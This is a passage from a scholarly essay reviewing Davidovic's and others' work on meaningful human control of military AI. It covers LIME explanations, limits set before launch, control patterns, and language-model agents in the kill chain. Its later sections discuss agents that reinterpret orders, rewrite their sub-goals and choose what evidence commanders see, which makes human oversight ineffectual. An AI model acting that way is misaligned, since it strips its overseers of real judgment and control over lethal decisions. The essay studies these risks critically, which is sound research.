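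Explanations can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, and showed its outputs to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted it at first, but three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

But the formula only approximates the classifier, and it may misrepresent what the classifier responds to. Suppose the carpet spans four patches, and the classifier gives a score of 1 if all four are visible and 0 otherwise. Every patch is then essential. But in the random copies, the other three are all visible only one time in eight, so each patch gets a weight of about 1/8. Garreau and Mardaoui derived this pattern for simple shape detectors (with p patches, the weight is about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹). An investigator who saw four small weights could wrongly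 conclude that the carpet hardly mattered.

Hiding patches also causes problems. If LIME paints over a plain gray carpet with its average color, the carpet looks the same, so its weight may be near zero even if it determined the label. A list of patches also can't express a cause that spans the whole picture, such as dust or low sun. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this kind of limit, giving the example of a classifier that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro". Because LIME hides patches at random, a second run may highlight different ones. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this instability among the method's main problems, along with poor fidelity to the original model.

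*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) gives some idea of the problem's size outside images. It describes a test on three lending datasets that used LIME's explanations as rules for predicting a model's positive decisions. The false-positive rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%, whereas a faithful explanation would have scored zero. The test is harsh because LIME is only meant to describe how a model behaves near one case. Newer methods may fix part of the problem. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports one that follows the original model more closely and more consistently.

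Even a perfect explanation of the label would not fully explain the strike. The investigator would learn that the carpet's shape produced the label, but not why a commander thought such a label was a sufficient basis for killing.

### Can the military hold anyone it likes responsible?

Davidovic allows responsibility to be assigned arbitrarily, as long as the assignment is clear. This doesn't fit easily with her remark that we probably want the responsible person to have enough of an explanation to form a justified belief. Otherwise they may never be justified in using the system, and their ignorance might excuse them when it goes wrong.

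Suppose an air force draws lots to decide who answers for the drone, and picks a supply officer who has never seen the classifier's test results. The assignment is clear, but the officer has no justified belief about whether the drone is fit to use. The air force could draw lots only among people with the right training, or use the lottery only to decide who owes compensation. Davidovic could accept either change, but without one she can't say that a clear assignment is enough.

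She also doesn't say what the belief has to be about. If the officer has to believe that *this man* is carrying a launcher, the classifier's overall accuracy is poor evidence. In the invented example, it classifies 96% of people correctly, but 30 of the 70 people it flags as armed are civilians, so 43% of its flags are wrong. The belief might instead be that using the drone in a certain place is an acceptable risk. In that case, the officer needs to know how often the classifier makes each kind of error in similar places, but doesn't need LIME.

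### Limits that people set before launch

Wood (2026) relies on roughly the second kind of belief in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. Wood argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when it is off the loop, with nobody able to guide or stop it after launch. On this view, people must control the rules the weapon follows, but they don't have to control each shot.

They can do this in several ways. They choose the hardware, and a weapon with a five-mile range can't attack a city fifty miles away. They decide where and when it operates, and set targeting parameters such as which sensors have to agree, what confidence level is required and what the weapon must never strike. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it near farmland only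 at night. If the commander understands the weapon well enough to predict roughly what it will do, it extends the commander's will, and the commander remains responsible for the results, including accidents that were a known risk.

Wood contrasts this with people "offloading" their will to software. An analyst who approves whatever strikes a program recommends is in the loop but may not control anything. Many of the people in the robot experiment, who gave up their own answers for random ones, were in nearly the same position. The analyst example is a good objection to the view that pressing a button before each strike guarantees control.

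The danger to the man with the carpet depends largely on what the drone is for. A commander who limits it to armored vehicles removes the danger of mistaking his carpet for a launcher. If the drone has to find armed people in a town, limits on time and place help much less, because people carrying carpets and people carrying launchers may be on the same street on the same afternoon.

The argument works best for responsibility. An identifiable person chose the limits knowing the risks, and a court can ask whether the choice was reasonable. Wood also insists that deployers be competent, which rules out the supply officer. The argument only partly satisfies accountability, because a record of the limits shows why the commander launched the drone but not why the classifier mistook a carpet for a weapon.

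The limits serve safety if tests show that they reduce harm, but control in Wood's sense doesn't guarantee this. On his view, somebody who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun and is merely exercising it criminally. This makes sense for assigning blame, but that kind of control doesn't protect people nearby.

Dignity is even harder to secure, because nobody considers the man before the drone kills him. Wood could reply that machines don't decide anything, so the humans who deploy them still do the killing. That might be enough if dignity only requires that a human does the killing, but not if somebody has to look at this particular man and judge that he may be killed. The limits also don't give the townspeople any say, although a parliament could debate the limits if the military published them.

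### When purposes conflict

Davidovic accepts that a call for human control may have several purposes, and wants institutions to be explicit about the main ones. She gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Sometimes none is needed, because different people can serve different purposes. Developers can work on the carpet problem, a commander can answer for the launch, and an investigator can examine the logs.

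The reviewer who raises the errors from 40 to 44 is a harder case, because respecting dignity requires a person at the point where having one makes the results worse. One could give safety priority. Laux notes that the European Parliament proposed wording like this for the AI Act in 2023, saying that humans should not interfere with a system if that increases the risks or harms its performance. Aircraft makers have disagreed on a similar question. Some let the automated flight system override the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot override the system. But they were choosing between ways to keep passengers safe, so their experience doesn't show how much safety a military should give up for the dignity of the people it targets.

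A compromise would be to keep the reviewer as long as the extra errors stay below some limit. Four in 1,000 might be tolerable and forty might not, but somebody would have to justify the limit. If no arrangement is both safe enough and respectful enough, the military can decide not to use the drone against people, which also counts as human control in Davidovic's broad sense.

Purposes can also conflict over how much information to disclose. Townspeople can't challenge the drone's targeting rules without knowing them. But if the military announces that the classifier looks for long objects on people's shoulders, fighters will carry their launchers some other way, perhaps rolled up in carpets. The classifier would then miss more attackers, and people carrying real carpets would be in more danger. The military could show the rules to a parliamentary committee in secret, but then the townspeople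 would have to trust the committee to object for them.

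## How the article was received and how Davidovic developed it

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, who design military systems, have probably made the most use of Davidovic's list of purposes. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they quote all five and say that each matters for military AI. They then describe five patterns of control, from the simplest to the most complex.

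| Pattern | Example | What the humans need |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One soldier steers a small reconnaissance drone | An accurate picture of the situation, including what is morally at stake |
| Distributed real-time | A pilot, a sensor operator and others share control of a Reaper drone | A picture that is complete between them, even if each person has only part of it |
| Prior | A Harpy munition searches for a specified type of radar for up to two hours, then attacks it | The ability to foresee what the weapon will meet |
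| Goal-based | A fictional microdrone hunts a person from a photograph of their face | The same foresight, plus an understanding of how the system turns goals into actions |
| Human-machine teaming | Soldiers and robot dogs search a house together | Justified trust in the robots as teammates |

Prior control works only if the world matches what the human expected. Suppose someone programs a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the drone flies over an unforeseen funeral procession, the human may have lost control, even though the drone followed its instructions. Goal-based control is more demanding. The operator of the microdrone would have to know how it behaves when bystanders surround the target or when the target's face is partly hidden. Van Diggelen and colleagues think an operator is unlikely to know this, so they judge the microdrone unethical.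 They consider human-machine teaming not yet feasible.

They recommend choosing a pattern to suit the task. Fast combat, poor radio links, the need for silence and large numbers of robots favor the more complex patterns, while unpredictable and risky tasks favor the simpler ones. They also warn that the complex patterns make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Apart from responsibility, the five purposes play almost no part in the choice, whereas Davidovic would have started with them. For a version of the Harpy that hunted soldiers instead of radars, she would first ask whether the aim was responsibility or dignity, since instructions given in advance serve responsibility better than dignity.

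They also change the meaning of one purpose, institutional stability. For them, it matters because it must be clear when somebody who uses AI in a war has broken international law. Davidovic meant public trust, which the mere appearance of control can sometimes produce. These aims call for different designs, because investigators of war crimes need records of who decided what, while an institution that only wants to look as if humans are in control doesn't need such records and might prefer not to have them.

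### What twelve experts noticed

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025), in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, call Davidovic's conceptual work "helpful" but say it lacks a "forward looking approach" to understanding human control across disciplines. They instead interviewed twelve experts: four in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one from the military.

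They presented eight systems, ranging from an ordinary car to a computer virus modeled on Stuxnet and an AI agent that spreads disinformation. The experts looked at three systems at a time and said how two were alike but different from the third. For example, an expert might say that people control a car and a Reaper continuously but control a Harpy only before launch. The expert then rated all eight systems from 1 to 5 on that difference.

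The experts came up with 156 scales. The researchers merged similar ones by hand into 17 shared scales, which left 26 that only one expert had mentioned and some whose meaning was unclear. None of the shared scales appeared in all twelve interviews. The average overlap between two experts was about 0.18, where 1 would mean they used exactly the same scales. Autonomy, destructiveness and the timing of control appeared most often.

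The experts also rated how morally permissible each system was. On average they rated the disinformation agent worst, followed by the face-hunting microdrone, but they disagreed a lot. Some thought the microdrone highly immoral because facial recognition is unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and the radar-hunting munition.

The researchers turned the shared scales into a map of design choices. For instance, a covert mission limits radio signals, so the system needs more autonomy, which reduces its operator's need to follow events in real time. Such a map is useful to engineers, and Davidovic's article contains nothing similar.

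The low overlap suggests that specialists often talk past each other, although the method probably exaggerates this because participants had to keep inventing distinctions in their own words. The researchers knew of no comparable study they could use to judge whether 0.18 is unusually low. The shared scales include timing and human involvement but not safety, responsibility or dignity, which fits Davidovic's complaint that people discuss who and when but not why. This is weak support, though, because the interviewers asked the experts how the systems differ, not what human control is for, and people may want to control two very different systems for the same reason.

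### Brief citations and little direct criticism

Other researchers cite the article more briefly. Atay Kozlovski, in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, cites it with two other works for the point that the term "meaningful human control" has remained vague and contested in law. Laux cites it among sources for the values that human oversight promotes, such as accountability and dignity. Wood uses it to show that the idea has spread from weapons to AI in general. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) cites it with four other works on the growing need for human control and accountability, although Davidovic wrote the article partly to criticize general calls of this kind. None of these citations depends on her argument that purpose comes first.

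Nobody seems to have published a sustained criticism of the article. This is weak evidence that the article is right, because it is only a few pages long and few people would object to its advice that institutions should say what they want.

Kozlovski raises at least one objection to Davidovic without presenting it as one, and nobody else has made the disagreement explicit. Davidovic allowed arbitrary assignments of responsibility as long as they were clear. Kozlovski says that arbitrarily naming the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible for the fatal Uber crash wouldn't meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. That person would need the right training, and the system would have to make it feasible for them to act on their responsibility.

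### Types and targets of human involvement

Davidovic's next step was to divide up the question further. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, a three-page comment that appeared in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence in October 2025, Davidovic (2025) argued that humans can exert control over AI in various ways, and that policies need a careful taxonomy of them before anyone can act on them. According to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she is a senior researcher, the taxonomy covers three things:

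- the *purposes* of human involvement, or why we want humans involved;
- its *types*, or what kind of involvement we want;
- its *targets*, or what exactly our policies are meant to govern.

In her 2026 paper, Davidovic gives control, judgment, deliberation, preserving intent and preserving values as examples of types. An army might want a missile to carry out its commander's intentions, so that someone is accountable for the strike, but not want anyone to steer it. A rule's target could presumably be the missile, the software that recommended the strike, or the whole process that led to it.

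The types fill a gap in Davidovic's 2023 account. She asked where the human belongs and what they need to know, but not what they should do there. Two officers could have the same information at the same point in the kill chain, but if one checks that the software works and the other considers whether a particular man may be killed, only the second does anything for dignity.

In two footnotes to *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) criticize the 2025 comment for imprecise language such as "AI tools" and "AI weapons". They survey military systems from facial recognition to office chatbots and argue that each raises different problems, so people should name the system they mean. The imprecision is slightly awkward for a comment that asks policymakers to say exactly what they are governing, but the criticism concerns Davidovic's wording and not her taxonomy. It applies more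 strongly to the 2023 article, because that article covers parole scores, drones and self-driving vehicles in a few pages. Davidovic's next paper is much more specific.

### Agents that decide what the commander sees

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, an April 2026 preprint, Davidovic uses the purposes of meaningful human control to test agents built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots). She considers their military use for data fusion, which means combining drone video, satellite images, patrol reports and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield.

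Older software does this by following rules that people set or train into it beforehand, such as sending an alert when something crosses a perimeter. An agent makes its own plan, uses tools such as sensors and databases, checks the results and tries again until it reaches its goal. If a commander tells it that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, the agent might search the video for a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, even though nobody programmed it to look for hostages.

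Davidovic admits it is unclear how far militaries have got with this. Her main example of a data-fusion platform is Lattice, from the defense company Anduril, and she knows of no public evidence that it is built around such an agent. But the US military's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

She thinks four features make these agents useful but also displace human judgment. The first is *initiative*, since the agent decides when to gather more evidence and when to ask a human. The second is *interpretation*, since a language model may have to interpret even a programmed rule about when it must ask. The agent is also *goal-oriented*, so it might break an order to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller tasks and reorder them when a new radar track appears. Finally, it has a *dynamic memory*. If the shade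 of a tree once changed the apparent color of an enemy vehicle, the agent may accept a less certain match the next time. An observer who sees it treat two similar vehicles differently can't easily tell whether it made a mistake or used a relevant memory.

Van Diggelen and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about goals. They think goal-based control clearly fails for an order as broad as "win the battle", because the order is too ambiguous for a human to predict what the system will do.

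Davidovic's argument then depends on the minimum standard that human judgment, of whatever kind we want, should be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome. The intentions behind the mission and the data about possible targets mainly explain why a military struck one target rather than another. If agents interpret the intentions and select the data, the judgment that explains the strike is mostly not human. She concludes that human presence in that part of the kill chain is ineffectual "for almost any purpose".

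### The officer, the prosecutor and other objections

Davidovic uses an analogy to answer the objection that a human still approves the strike. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene of a murder and that the accused owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out that video supports the accused's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. To explain the mistake, we would point to what the officer left out, not to the prosecutor's signature. The agent is in the officer's position, and the human who approves the strike is in the prosecutor's.

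Commanders have always depended on staff to filter information, but when a human analyst does the filtering, a human judgment still explains the strike, and one can question the analyst about it later. The analogy is also slightly too favorable to the military, because an accused person has a lawyer who can produce the alibi in court and the target of an air strike doesn't.

The analogy is less convincing about safety. Suppose the agent recommends a strike on the man with the carpet and passes on the drone's video. If an officer sees the carpet and refuses, the officer's judgment explains why the man is alive. Davidovic could answer that the agent decides whether the officer gets the video. But a standard based on explanation can't replace tests of how often that causes a wrong strike, and in 2023 she wanted to use testing alone to decide where humans belong for the sake of safety.

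She considers two other objections. One is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they develop and test the agent. She agrees that humans needn't decide at every step, but thinks that an agent that rewrites its own sub-goals can end up so far from anyone's intentions that those intentions no longer explain what it does. She doesn't say how far is too far, and calls this one of the most important questions in the debate. Her reply wouldn't defeat Wood's appeal to limits set before launch if those are hard limits, such as a missile's range. The appeal would be much weaker if the agent had to interpret the limits.

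The other objection is that humans could supervise the agents as they work. She takes this seriously, since real oversight would satisfy at least some people who want human judgment. But agents process far too much data for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need help from another AI, which would also have to interpret things. The person would then be judging whether the agents work properly rather than whether to strike a target. She leaves open whether this would be enough.

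Davidovic says these agents can't meet the requirement of human judgment and control in the UN draft, but that draft is about lethal autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets to a human may not count as one. Her argument fits better with the REAIM process, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, whose advisory commission considers the whole life cycle of military systems.

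### What she recommends

In a summary for BABL AI, the algorithm-auditing company where she is chief ethics officer, Davidovic calls a ban on these uses "the logical implication of the argument". In the paper itself she rejects a ban as unrealistic and leaves open whether an ideal world would have one. Her other proposals are:

1. Militaries shouldn't make human judgment a central safeguard in places where it can't have much effect, because doing so distracts from better ones.
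2. They need new methods of testing, including deliberate attempts to make the agents fail and tests of humans and agents together.
3. They should require technical safeguards, including parts of the agent's control software that no language model interprets.
4. Where human judgment remains, they should limit how far it can be from the outcome. The limit should depend on why they want the judgment, and on how law and ordinary language attribute causes.

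The first three proposals make sense if militaries are going to use the agents anyway. But Davidovic also concludes that some of these uses can't be justified under current and foreseeable conditions, and better testing doesn't obviously change that. The difficulty of an international ban is no reason for a particular army to buy the agents. She would probably say her conclusion is conditional. If ethical use requires human judgment, these agents don't meet that requirement, so we have to give up either the agents or the requirement, and the paper doesn't settle which.

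### What changed after 2023

The four purposes on the 2026 list are safety, responsibility, dignity and institutional stability. Davidovic cites the 2023 article for the list but doesn't explain why democratic engagement and consent are missing. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic 2022), an earlier essay on weapons, didn't list this purpose either. The military subject may be the reason, since enemy soldiers don't consent to being targets. But civilians who live near the targets and voters at home still have a stake in how a military uses AI. If an AI agent reinterprets its orders, a parliament can't easily know which targeting policy it is approving.

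In the 2026 paper she also mentions a reason on neither list, that only humans can really apply the laws of war because those who wrote them had humans in mind. This reason is close to the legal purpose in the UN text.

Davidovic's view of accountability also changed, though less visibly. In 2023 she treated it as one of several purposes of human control, and she thought that software such as LIME could sometimes serve it. She now requires a human judgment to be part of the explanation, whatever the purpose of control. This demand is much stronger, and it fits poorly with the idea that different purposes need different kinds of control.

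It also conflicts most directly with the earlier article. In 2023 Davidovic allowed that appearances might serve a purpose. Now she calls nominal human involvement in these systems "little more than window-dressing" that won't contribute substantively to any of the key aims, which still include institutional stability.

The 2022 essay had already warned of "pretend human control", so this doesn't mean that she changed her mind after 2023. In one of its examples, people testing software that identifies targets stop trusting it whenever something that looks like a school bus is nearby. The software is right, so its developers remove the distracting information from the screen. The testers then follow its advice more often, and correctly. The system has become more accurate, but it is doubtful how much control the testers have when developers have adjusted the screen until the testers agree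 with the software.

The positions are compatible if we read the 2023 article as describing what appearances can do. Davidovic didn't endorse keeping a human for the sake of trust there, and safety wasn't at stake in her example of the backup driver. In the kill chain, an officer who signs off for show may reassure the public about a system that isn't safe, and may draw attention away from the tests that could make it safer. So Davidovic can consistently say that appearances sometimes produce trust and that militaries shouldn't seek trust this way. But then she should say that window dressing is a bad way to pursue institutional stability, not that it contributes nothing to that stability.
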